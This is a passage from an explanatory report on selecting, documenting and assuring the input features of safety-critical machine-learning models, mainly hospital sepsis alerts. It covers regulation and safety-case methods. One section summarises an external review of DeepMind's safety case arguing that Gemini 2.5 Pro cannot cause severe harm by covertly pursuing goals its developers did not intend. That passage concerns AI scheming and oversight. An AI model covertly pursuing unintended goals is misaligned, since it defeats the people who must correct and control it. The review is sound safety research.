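| Source and owner | Laboratory information system, final results only. The head of clinical chemistry owns the input and gives 30 days' notice of changes |
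| Time of availability | When the result reaches the live system, typically 75 minutes after the blood sample |
| Reason for use | Hazard: the alert stays silent for a septic patient whose blood pressure is still normal |
| Expected direction of effect | Higher lactate raises the predicted risk if the other inputs stay the same |
| Known proxies | The existence of a result shows that a doctor was worried enough to order the test |
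| Missing-value policy | Use each result for six hours, then treat lactate as missing. If the laboratory link fails, switch to the fallback model |
| Shifts considered | New analyser or unit, a protocol that orders the test for everyone, more patients with liver disease (who clear lactate slowly) |
| Tests done | A model retrained without lactate misses 26 of 100 septic patients instead of 20. Adding 1 mmol/L lowered the predicted risk in 12 of 2,000 test records, all with lactate above 15. Multiplying every result by nine raised an alarm after 70 minutes |
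| Rejected alternatives | Lactate order (reveals a doctor's suspicion). Blood acidity (similar information, available for fewer patients). Change since the previous result (only 18% of patients have two results) |
| Approval | Clinical safety officer, 3 March 2026, adult wards only. Review after any change of analyser |

Developers should write down the expected direction before testing so that the test can show whether they were wrong. Here the prediction failed for 12 records, probably because few patients in the training data had such high lactate. The safety officer might accept this if the alert sounds for all 12 patients anyway, but the written record should then include that reason.

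The entry also shows a weakness that the developers did not remove. They rejected the lactate order as an input, but the model can still detect whether a result exists. If the hospital starts to test every patient, the model may overestimate the risk for patients with normal results. Someone planning the new protocol could find this warning in the record. The developers could also test for the problem in advance with data from a ward that already tests everyone.

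If a full entry takes two hours, documenting 15 inputs takes 30 hours, but documenting the 7,491 inputs in Nastl and Hardt's hospital-death task would take about 15,000 hours, more than seven years of one person's work. A developer with that many inputs could write one entry for each source and full entries only for inputs that the hazard analysis requires or that tests show to be influential. Grouping inputs this way makes a single bad one easier to miss, as it does in Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets.

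Records also go out of date. Before each release, software can compare the record with the model's current inputs and stop the release if any input appears in only one of them. This check can show that the record is complete, but a person still has to judge whether the reasons in it are right.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding on providers of high-risk AI systems. A sepsis alert is high-risk if EU medical device law requires an independent body to assess it. Under Article 10, providers must have suitable practices for managing training and test data, including where the data come from, how they are prepared and what they are assumed to measure. For lactate, this would include the conversion of units and the assumption that a result still describes the patient six hours later. Providers must also identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance and ensure that the data reflect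 the setting where people will use the system.

Article 13 requires the instructions for the hospital or other user to include specifications for the input data "when appropriate". Annex IV requires the technical documentation to give the rationale for key design choices and describe the origin and selection of the training data. Authorities can request this documentation, but customers do not normally see it. A feature record would supply much of the required information. However, none of the three provisions explicitly requires an entry for each input, so a provider could probably describe 60 inputs as a group.

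The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need an independent assessment, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A provider has to check the amended text before relying on the later dates.

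These articles mostly do not apply to cars and civil aircraft. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes rules under each sector's own laws. The stop-sign detector's designers would therefore not have to comply with Article 10 directly.

### US device guidance and European aviation guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that a company applying to market a device describe each model's inputs and outputs, its features and the process for selecting them. This recommendation comes closer to a feature record than the EU articles do, because a description of the selection process could include inputs the developers rejected. FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, so a company can satisfy the law in another way. It still has to convince the agency that the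 device is safe and effective, and reviewers can ask for missing information.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. Applicants first define the operating conditions in which the model must work, then set quality requirements for the data, including accuracy, resolution and traceability to a source. If they transform raw data into features, they document the transformation. The paper is not binding, but it indicates what the agency is likely to ask applicants. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal guidance.

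The safety of the Porsche road-noise model depended on tyres and road surfaces that were not among its inputs. EASA's approach would have helped, because a description of the operating conditions would have to include them.

### What US record software had to disclose

The most specific US rule on inputs came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

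ONC completed the rule, known as HTI-1, in December 2023. From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give selected users a plain-language description of it. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* (2024) counts 31 required items, or "source attributes", for predictive tools and 13 for tools based on published evidence. The 31 items included the tool's intended use, known risks, training data, test results and maintenance. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their tools.

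People often describe the rule as a duty to disclose a model's input variables, but the duty was much narrower. The regulation, which ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) reproduces, required developers to state whether they used any of nine variables as inputs:

- race, ethnicity and language
- sexual orientation, gender identity and sex
- date of birth
- social determinants of health, such as housing
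- assessments of health status

In March 2025 ONC stopped requiring certified software to support the data on sexual orientation and gender identity.

The list reflects a concern with fairness. It would have revealed the race multiplier in the 2009 kidney equation, which is the kind of model ONC had in mind. But the developer of a sepsis model would have had to disclose only its use of age and other listed variables, not lactate or antibiotic orders. The nine variables were a minimum, so a developer could have volunteered the others or mentioned antibiotic orders among the known limitations. A hospital that relied on the minimum would not have learned about the use of antibiotic orders, which made Epic's original model look better than it was.

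Other parts of the description could still have helped, because developers had to report how well a tool performed on data from a different source or state that they had no such results. A hospital that saw there were no such results for a sepsis model would have had good reason to test it locally.

The rule had other gaps. Developers could enter "Unknown" for missing information, although ONC expected them to look for it first. They did not have to describe another company's tool unless they supplied it as part of their certified product, even if the tool took data from their software and returned predictions to it. ONC also set no standard measure of validity or fairness, which made tools from different vendors harder to compare.

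### The removal of the disclosure duty

At the end of 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged doctors to tell their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, under a new administration, the office proposed to abolish them. Its proposal, in the Federal Register (2025), gave several reasons:

- Developers reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the descriptions. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.
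- ONC had estimated in HTI-1 that the rule would save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models. It now believed that the benefits were not appearing.
- The duty applied to makers of certified record software but not to many other companies selling similar tools, and ONC lacked the authority to treat them all alike.
- Developers said that the requirements were a burden and slowed innovation.
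- A January 2025 executive order told agencies to review actions taken under the previous administration's order on AI. ONC acknowledged that it had first proposed the duty more than six months before that earlier order.

The lack of evidence for any benefit is a weak argument. The descriptions had been available for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, and the rule did not require anyone to report how often users opened them. Good evidence that a description had led a hospital to reject a poor model would probably have taken longer to appear. ONC's statement about public evidence may well be true, but it does not show that nobody used the descriptions.

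The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. A hospital could buy one sepsis model from its record vendor and another from a separate company, and only the first would have to come with a description. The EHR Association, which represents record vendors, called this "simply unacceptable" in a letter that the proposal quotes. Extending the requirement to everyone would also have solved the problem, but ONC could not do that alone.

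Most public comments on this part of the proposal opposed it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Some commenters pointed out that the descriptions were mainly useful to the people who buy and oversee software, not to a clinician on a night shift. This is a good answer to ONC's point about clinicians' time, because a purchasing committee might read a description once and use it to decide whether thousands of patients are exposed to the model. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA) commented that it had supported the original rule partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent.

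ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC removed only 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, though it had proposed to remove 34. As proposed, it still abolished the AI descriptions and the duty to manage risks. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the rule in general terms.

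The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The estimate for the proposal was $1.53 billion, the present value of all future savings at a 7% discount rate, or roughly $107 million a year. ONC removed far fewer criteria than it had proposed, so most of the savings probably come from changes in both versions, unless ONC also changed its method. Neither total shows how much the AI descriptions cost. On ONC's original estimate, better sepsis models alone could have been worth more than the whole rule is now expected to save, so the economic case depends on whether that benefit was real.

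The disclosure duty is still in force in early December 2026 but ends on 28 December. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For those tools, the federal nondiscrimination rule will remain. Since May 2025, it has required hospitals that receive federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. Hospitals will still have to look for these inputs after 28 December, but their record vendors will no longer have to disclose them as a condition of certification.

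Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every model update. For safety, a hospital should ask for more, because a contract that copies the old rule would also copy its list of nine variables. The contract could instead require a complete list of inputs, stating when each becomes available and what the model does when it is missing. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

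### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Researchers who publish clinical prediction models have their own standards. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of what a paper should report. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's methods were sound and whether its results apply to their patients. Neither has legal force, although journals can require authors to follow TRIPOD+AI. Both use the word "predictors" for inputs.

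| Question about predictors | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| How did the researchers choose them? | Describe the initial choice and any selection before model building | Judge whether the method of selection was sound |
| What are they? | Define each one, and state how and when someone measured it | Judge whether the definition and measurement were similar for all patients |
| Could knowledge of the outcome have influenced them? | Report any steps taken to prevent this | Judge whether those who assessed them knew the outcome |
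| Are they available in time? | State when someone measured them | Judge whether all are available when people would use the model |
| What if one is missing in practice? | Describe how users should handle poor or unavailable data | No equivalent question |

The 37 studies in which Ramadan and colleagues found diagnosis codes from the same hospital stay among the inputs illustrate the difference. An author could satisfy TRIPOD+AI's item on predictors by reporting a definition and a time for every code. A reader who applied PROBAST+AI to the same paper should still object that the model is unusable because the codes are not available in time for the prediction. The reader could not find this fault if the paper's reporting were incomplete.

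Antibiotic orders are harder to catch. They could pass both of PROBAST+AI's questions, on timing and on knowledge of the outcome, if those are read literally, because the doctor only suspects sepsis when ordering the antibiotics. A reviewer would also have to ask whether the person who produced the input already suspected the outcome.

### How much developers disclose

Papers that present models often omit basic information. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022) checked 152 studies against the original TRIPOD checklist and found that the median study reported about 39% of the applicable items. These studies appeared before TRIPOD+AI, so the result does not show whether the newer checklist has improved reporting.

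Documentation for commercial models had a similar score. In *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor*, Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022) checked the documentation for 12 of Epic's models against the combined items from 15 reporting guidelines. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied. Epic had not written the documents to meet these guidelines, and no document could reasonably include everything in all 15. The score is therefore better evidence that hospitals lacked information than that Epic had broken any accepted rule.

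Both figures cover all kinds of information, from funding to test results, so a document could score badly even if it names every input, or score well even if it omits the most important one. A researcher could measure disclosure of inputs directly by comparing each vendor's published list with the columns that the live software reads, but would need access to the software.

### What the rules leave out

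The table compares some fields of the feature record with what four of these texts ask for.

| Field | EU AI Act | US disclosure rule, until 28 December 2026 | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of every input | Input specifications, when appropriate | Nine variables only | Yes | Checks consistency |
| Time of availability | Not explicitly | No | Time of measurement | Yes |
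| Reason for use | Rationale for key design choices | No | How researchers chose the candidates | No |
| Expected direction of effect | No | No | No | No |
| Owner of the source | Origin of the data, but no named owner | No | No | No |
| Response to a missing input | Resilience to faults in general | No | Yes | No |
| Reasons for rejecting an input | Not explicitly | No | Selection process, but not a reason for each input | No |

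Failing to name an owner matters little in a research paper, since most models in research papers never go into use. It matters more for a model in service, because the owner is the person who would know about a planned change.

The reasons for rejecting an input are useful mainly to later developers. Suppose a new team takes over the sepsis alert and finds a column of antibiotic orders that the model does not use. Adding it cuts missed cases on old records from 20 to 8 in every 100, so without a record of why it was rejected, the team may conclude that its predecessors overlooked it. A one-line note that doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis would keep the team from adding the column, or at least show it which test to run first.

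A list of rejected inputs also helps a reviewer distinguish a deliberate omission from an oversight. If the record lists steroid prescriptions neither as an input nor as a rejected input, the developers may never have considered patients whose medication hides a fever. Companies may not want to publish such a list, because it would show competitors which ideas had failed, but they could still share it in confidence with a regulator or a hospital's safety reviewers.

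## Arguing and reviewing the choice in a safety case

A hospital or regulator that did not help choose a model's inputs needs a reason to accept them. Developers use the facts about each input in the feature record to build a safety case, an argument that outsiders can check. AMLAS, the method from Paterson and colleagues, gives developers a structure for the argument, but it covers data collection in more detail than the choice of inputs.

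### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) starts from the safety requirements for the whole system. Developers work through its six stages alongside ordinary development, and each stage produces one piece of the safety argument. They may have to go back a stage or two, for example to collect more images if a detector fails in fog. The table draws on the full guidance, and the last column lists what a reviewer of the inputs should also ask for.

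| Stage | Main task | What AMLAS asks about inputs | What the reviewer should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Assign safety requirements to the model and describe its setting | Which devices may supply data, such as types of X-ray machine | What the model must know to avoid each hazard |
| 2. Requirements | Set limits for performance and robustness | The range of conditions to tolerate, such as rain, glare or a failed sensor | Changes in human practice, such as how often doctors order a test |
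| 3. Data | Set requirements for the data, then collect and check them | The features needed, and the reasons for any method of filling gaps | A timestamp audit, and a reason for each input kept or rejected |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, pick one and log the decisions | Nothing specific | How the developers selected inputs, and on which records |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data its developers have not seen | Performance across the range of conditions from stage 2 | Tests of which inputs the model relies on |
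| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test it in place and monitor it | Delays, faulty values and drift from the training data | An owner for each source, and a tested fallback |

In stage 3, developers set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. These requirements mostly concern which examples the data includes, rather than which input features describe each example. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign dataset with 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Checking the dataset against that list can reveal that it has no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. A similar check of hospital records could confirm that they include septic patients of every age who take steroids, but not reveal that the model has no input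 feature for steroid use. Under the guidance, developers should also state the "data features required to encode the domain", but it gives no method for choosing them.

The advice on missing values has a similar gap. In one example, developers of a heart-disease model find that many records lack a blood pressure reading, and they estimate it from the patient's age because the two correlate. Hawkins and colleagues require them to write this reason down. A reviewer should also ask why the reading is missing. If staff skip the measurement in patients who look well, the estimates will be too high for those patients, and a reviewer could not tell this from the written reason.

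Stage 6 can expose faults in Stage 1. When a team applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, clinical use revealed that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified this hazard during design, so the team had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis.

AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are right, so developers have to support that assumption elsewhere. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective. The published applications, which include emergency braking and wildfire alerts, are evidence that teams can use the method, but they do not measure whether it prevents harm.

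### Goal Structuring Notation

AMLAS presents its arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes and arrows. A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy for dividing the claim into smaller ones. Each smaller claim has its own rectangle, and each branch continues down until it ends in a circle that refers to evidence, such as a test report. Shapes at the side hold the context, assumptions and justifications. A diamond under a claim means that branch is not yet developed.

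For the stop-sign detector, the top rectangle would contain the claim that the detector meets its safety requirements on the roads where the car will drive. Context boxes would refer to descriptions of the roads, the car and the detector. One stated assumption would be that the hazard analysis gave the detector the right requirements. The strategy would be to argue separately about how developers built the detector and how they put it into service.

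*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. A clear diagram can still contain a bad argument. Suppose a rectangle states that an alarm works for patients on steroids, and the circle below it cites a test on 20,000 patients. The test supports the claim only if enough of those patients took steroids, and somebody has to show that they did. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument about AI for this kind of gap. That argument, which uses a different notation, places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning in between.

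Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for the UK's defence laboratory that deal with such gaps in two ways. A *side claim* explains why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. A *defeater* is a reason a claim might not hold. It can rebut the claim, as when a new test shows that an alarm misses half of all cases. It can also undercut the evidence for the claim, as when someone discovers that the test records came from patients in the training data. The alarm may still work well, but the test is no longer good evidence that it does.

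### Burton's causal model

To find defeaters, a reviewer needs to know how a choice of inputs can lead to harm. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes a chain with five links. The table applies it to a sepsis alarm that uses lactate orders as an input.

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | In the training records, doctors ordered the test only when they were worried |
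| Insufficiency in the model | It treats every order as a sign of sepsis |
| Triggering input | A routine order for a patient who is fairly well |
| Error | A high risk score |
| Failure | The alarm sounds and takes a nurse away from a sicker patient |

Burton sorts evidence into four categories: direct measurements of the failure rate, tests for particular weaknesses, measures that catch errors in operation, and measures taken during design. No single category is normally enough. A targeted test that adds an order to the records of healthy patients would reveal the problem in the table, but a failure rate measured at the hospital that supplied the training data would not, because routine orders are rare there.

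Burton writes the safety requirement as a contract between the model and its surroundings:

∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

The contract requires that, for every input i, the output M(i) satisfies the guarantee G if the assumptions A hold. For the alarm, one assumption might be that doctors order lactate tests only when they are worried. If a hospital starts to test everyone, that assumption becomes false. The contract then holds even if the alarm sounds for every patient, because it requires G only when A is true. The safety case therefore also has to show that the assumptions hold in use. Burton mentions that this needs a separate argument but does not develop one.

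*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) warns that developers who ignore use outside the intended scope may overestimate safety. Suppose an alarm misses 24 of every 100 septic patients within its intended scope and 60 of every 100 outside it. If a fifth of septic patients fall outside the scope, the alarm misses about 31 of every 100 overall.

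### An argument that the inputs are adequate

In this invented example, a hospital group has built a sepsis alarm for the adult wards of Hospital A. Its inputs are age, vital signs and current steroid prescriptions. The top claim is that, until the end of 2028, these inputs are adequate for the alarm to miss at most 30% of patients with sepsis on those wards and to sound for at most 10% of the other patients there. The strategy is to argue that the inputs have five properties.

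| The inputs are | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Each known hazard has an input or another safeguard. In a test with 1,000 septic patients, the alarm missed 24 of every 100 | The list of hazards is complete | A group of septic patients whose inputs look like those of healthy people |
| Available | In a four-week silent test, 97% of scores used complete inputs less than four hours old | Staffing is similar all year | The other 3% of scores belong mainly to the sickest patients |
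| Stable | The alarm meets both limits on records from Hospital B, and with thermometers that read 0.3°C too low | No credible shift is worse than these | A change in practice that alters what an input means |
| Used as intended | Among septic patients on steroids without a fever, changing the steroid entry to "no" silences 11 of 29 correct alarms | The edited records resemble real patients | After retraining, the same change silences none |
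| Monitored | In fault-injection tests, the system reported a frozen data feed within 30 minutes | Someone on duty acts on the report | At night, the reports go to an inbox that nobody reads |

The side claim has to justify treating these five properties as enough. An input choice can fail because a needed input is missing, illegitimate, unstable or broken, or because the trained model uses a good input badly. The five properties cover these failures only if "available" also means legitimate. Otherwise an antibiotic order would count as available, since it reaches the system immediately.

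All five properties must hold, so one unanswered defeater leaves the top claim unsupported. Sufficiency is the hardest to support, because no test on the existing columns can show that the list of hazards is complete. For example, many ward patients take paracetamol, which can hide a fever much as steroids do, and the alarm has no input for it. The 24 missed cases per 100 already include these patients, so the alarm may still meet its limit at Hospital A, but a reviewer should ask for the miss rate among patients taking paracetamol. If it were 45 per 100, the group would have good reason to add paracetamol as an input.

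The steroid test is also weak because the records contained only 40 septic patients who took steroids and had no fever. The alarm missed 11 of them, or 27.5 per 100, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be from 16 to 43 per 100. The limit applies to septic patients as a whole, so this result does not break it. The safety case should still state this uncertainty and name another safeguard, such as the nurses' routine checks.

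Attribution scores do not appear in the table, because they can be high for inputs that a model has not learned to use.

### Whether a lactate test was ordered

An earlier version of the alarm had an extra input that recorded whether anyone had ordered a lactate test in the past 12 hours. Several clinicians wanted to keep this input because it halved the number of missed cases. The developers compared both versions on 20,000 stays at Hospital A. Both versions sound when the other inputs indicate a high risk. The version with the extra input also sounds at medium risk if someone has ordered the test.

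| Risk from the other inputs | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| High | 760 | 1,140 |
| Medium, test ordered | 120 | 380 |
| Medium, no test ordered | 30 | 3,420 |
| Low | 90 | 14,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 |

Hospital B orders the test for every patient twice a day. Suppose that its patients are otherwise the same.

| | Hospital A, with the order | Hospital A, without it | Hospital B, with the order | Hospital B, without it |
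|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, per 100 with sepsis | 12 | 24 | 9 | 24 |
| False alarms, per 100 without sepsis | 8 | 6 | 26 | 6 |
| Alarms that are right | 37% | 40% | 16% | 40% |

At Hospital A, the version with the order meets both limits and misses half as many cases. At Hospital B, it sounds for 26 of every 100 patients without sepsis, above the limit of 10. The group has no plans to install the alarm at Hospital B, so supporters of the input could argue that the false alarms there do not matter.

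It matters because practice at Hospital A could move in the same direction. If r is the share of medium-risk patients without sepsis for whom someone orders the test, then

false alarms per 100 = 6 + 20r

At Hospital A, r is 0.1, which gives 8 false alarms. The alarm reaches its limit of 10 false alarms when r is 0.2, which would happen if doctors tested twice as many of these patients as they do now. A training campaign on sepsis could easily cause that increase.

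All 120 extra patients whom the alarm caught at Hospital A already had a lactate order, so a doctor was probably already concerned. For 90 of them, the doctor had also ordered antibiotics before the alarm sounded. The alarm could therefore have led to earlier treatment for at most 30 patients, or 3 of every 100 septic patients instead of 12, while nurses would respond to 380 more false alarms.

The group considered two ways to keep the input. It could monitor how often doctors order the test and switch to the other version when the rate rises. That would probably work, but the group would have to test and maintain two versions for those 3 patients. It could also ask doctors to record why they ordered the test and have the alarm ignore routine orders. This would make the input more stable, but the remaining orders would reflect almost nothing except a doctor's suspicion, so doctors would learn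 even less from the alarm.

The group therefore left out the test order. Without it, the alarm meets both limits at both hospitals, and with 1,000 septic patients the sampling error on the miss rate is only about 2.6 per 100 either way. The causal requirement MLFS1 might not have been enough to decide whether to include the order, because sepsis does lead doctors to order the test. If the alarm without the order had missed 34 of every 100 cases, the group would have had to look for a different input, since catching the 3 patients who might benefit would only have reduced the misses to 31.

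If someone later adds lactate results to the alarm, the group will have to reconsider, because the presence of a result reveals the order.

### The review procedure

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) is one of the most detailed recent accounts of a safety case review. Google DeepMind had argued that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing that argument. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

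Several of their recommendations apply to a review of inputs. Reviewers should form their own view of the risks before they read the developer's, because they may otherwise overlook the same risks the developer did. They should ask how long the case remains valid and what would invalidate it. They can also reject a case early if basic information is missing, instead of spending weeks reconstructing that information. The procedure below adapts this advice for a domain expert, a data engineer and a safety engineer who did not build the model.

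| Step | Reviewer | Evidence to demand | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the claim | Safety engineer | The requirement, setting, model version, end date and hazard analysis | Any of these is missing |
| 2. List the inputs the hazards require, then compare with the developers' list | Domain expert | The hazard analysis first, and only then the feature record | A required input is absent and no other safeguard covers the hazard |
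| 3. Trace each input from its source to the model | Data engineer | Live timestamps, raw records and the code that computes the inputs | An input arrives too late, or reveals that someone already suspects the answer |
| 4. Test the argument | Safety engineer | Results by site and patient group, tests with edited inputs, fault-injection results | A credible shift breaks a limit, or nobody has tested it |
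| 5. Write a counter-case and discuss it with the developers | All three | An answer to every defeater | A defeater has no answer, and nobody with the authority to do so has accepted the risk |

The data engineer works before the safety engineer examines the test results, because results from a model with an illegitimate input have no value as evidence, even if they look good. In the ward example, a nurse or doctor at step 2 would probably have listed paracetamol. The data engineer would have questioned the lactate order at step 3, and the records from Hospital B would have confirmed the problem at step 4.

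Reviewers should be especially wary of small tests. Twelve missed cases among 50 septic patients also give a rate of 24 per 100, but the 95% interval runs from about 14 to 37, so the result does not show that the alarm meets a limit of 30. The reviewers should ask for more records or a longer silent test, and reject the claim if the developers cannot supply either.

At step 5, counterexamples are often more useful than general doubts. DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues responded with the example of the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment. Reviewers of a sepsis alarm can search incident reports for patients the alarm would have missed. One missed patient proves little, since the limit allows some misses, but ten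 taking the same medication may indicate a missing input.

Reviewers need to be more independent when the possible harm is greater. Hawkins and colleagues recommend the same for verification, where independence can range from using another hospital's data to using another organisation's engineers.

The DeepMind review is evidence that outsiders can find serious gaps in a safety case with little help from the developer. It is weaker evidence for the framework the team used, Assurance 2.0, because one team member, Robin Bloomfield, had helped create it, and the team did not compare it with a less structured review by similar experts.

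### Criticisms of safety cases

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for a British Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, as saying that it was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the inquiry counted safety cases among the main factors behind the loss and described a "culture of paper safety". Haddon-Cave also called for better safety cases, writing that they should be "about managing risk, not assuming safety".

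Nancy Leveson's best-known objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People whose job is to show that an alarm is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and a regulator who reads their argument may adopt the same outlook. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

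Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, accept that this criticism is credible. They reject other criticisms as based on false premises, such as that developers always write safety cases at the end of a project. Peter Ladkin replied differently in a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asking why, if the bias is such a big problem, the people who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer from it too. His question suggests that abandoning safety cases would not remove the bias, but it does not show how to reduce it. Defeaters and counter-cases are plausible remedies because they make someone responsible for finding faults, but they work only if that person has the time and authority to reject the case.

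There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce harm. Habli and colleagues respond that nobody has established whether most other safety activities do either. That is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but it gives a hospital no reason to pay for one. Serious accidents are too rare for most organisations to compare how many occur with and without a safety case. Researchers could more easily plant faults in a set of input choices and test whether reviewers find more of them with a structured argument than with an ordinary report. This would measure fault detection, which is only one step towards preventing harm.

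*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other criticisms, including a lack of guidance on building good arguments, dependence on the regulatory culture and difficulty expressing uncertainty. Some researchers have tried to solve the last problem by calculating a confidence level for the top claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA, 2016) found little evidence that such techniques would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually support their technique with one example in which the result looks plausible.

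Suppose reviewers of the ward alarm are 95% confident in each of the five properties. If their doubts are independent, their confidence in all five together is 0.95⁵, or 77%. It could be as high as 95% if all the doubts come from one source, such as unreliable records, and in the worst case it is 75%. Nobody has measured how the doubts are related. A list of the unanswered doubts would be more useful to a hospital than any of these figures.

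The debate has become more active since developers of large AI models adopted safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that much of this work uses the term without following the established practice. Many of the cases concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests before release, whereas engineers in other industries build the case from the start of development until the system goes out of use. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that tests are only part of the argument. The same criticism applies to the choice of inputs. A team that doesn't start its safety case until after training can discover too late that the model has no input for steroids, and may then have to collect new data and start again.

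They also respond to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. This describes good practice well, but it does not show that companies under commercial pressure will follow it. Ibrahim Habli is an author of AMLAS and of both these defences of safety cases, so the three works are not independent.

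AI systems pose another problem for safety cases, which each describe one version of a system in one setting. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and proposed reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence. They point out that many applications depend on a language model from another company, which can change it without notice. An assessment of the old version may then no longer apply. They propose linking claims to measurements from the live system and updating the argument as the measurements change.

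This problem would affect a sepsis alarm that uses a language model to extract symptoms from nurses' notes. An update to the language model could change which notes it labels "confused", even though the nurses write exactly as before. The hospital could keep 500 notes with agreed symptoms and run every new version on them. If the extracted symptoms differ from the agreed ones by more than a set amount, the claim that the inputs are stable would no longer hold, and the alarm would switch to a version that doesn't use extracted symptoms until someone had repeated the tests.
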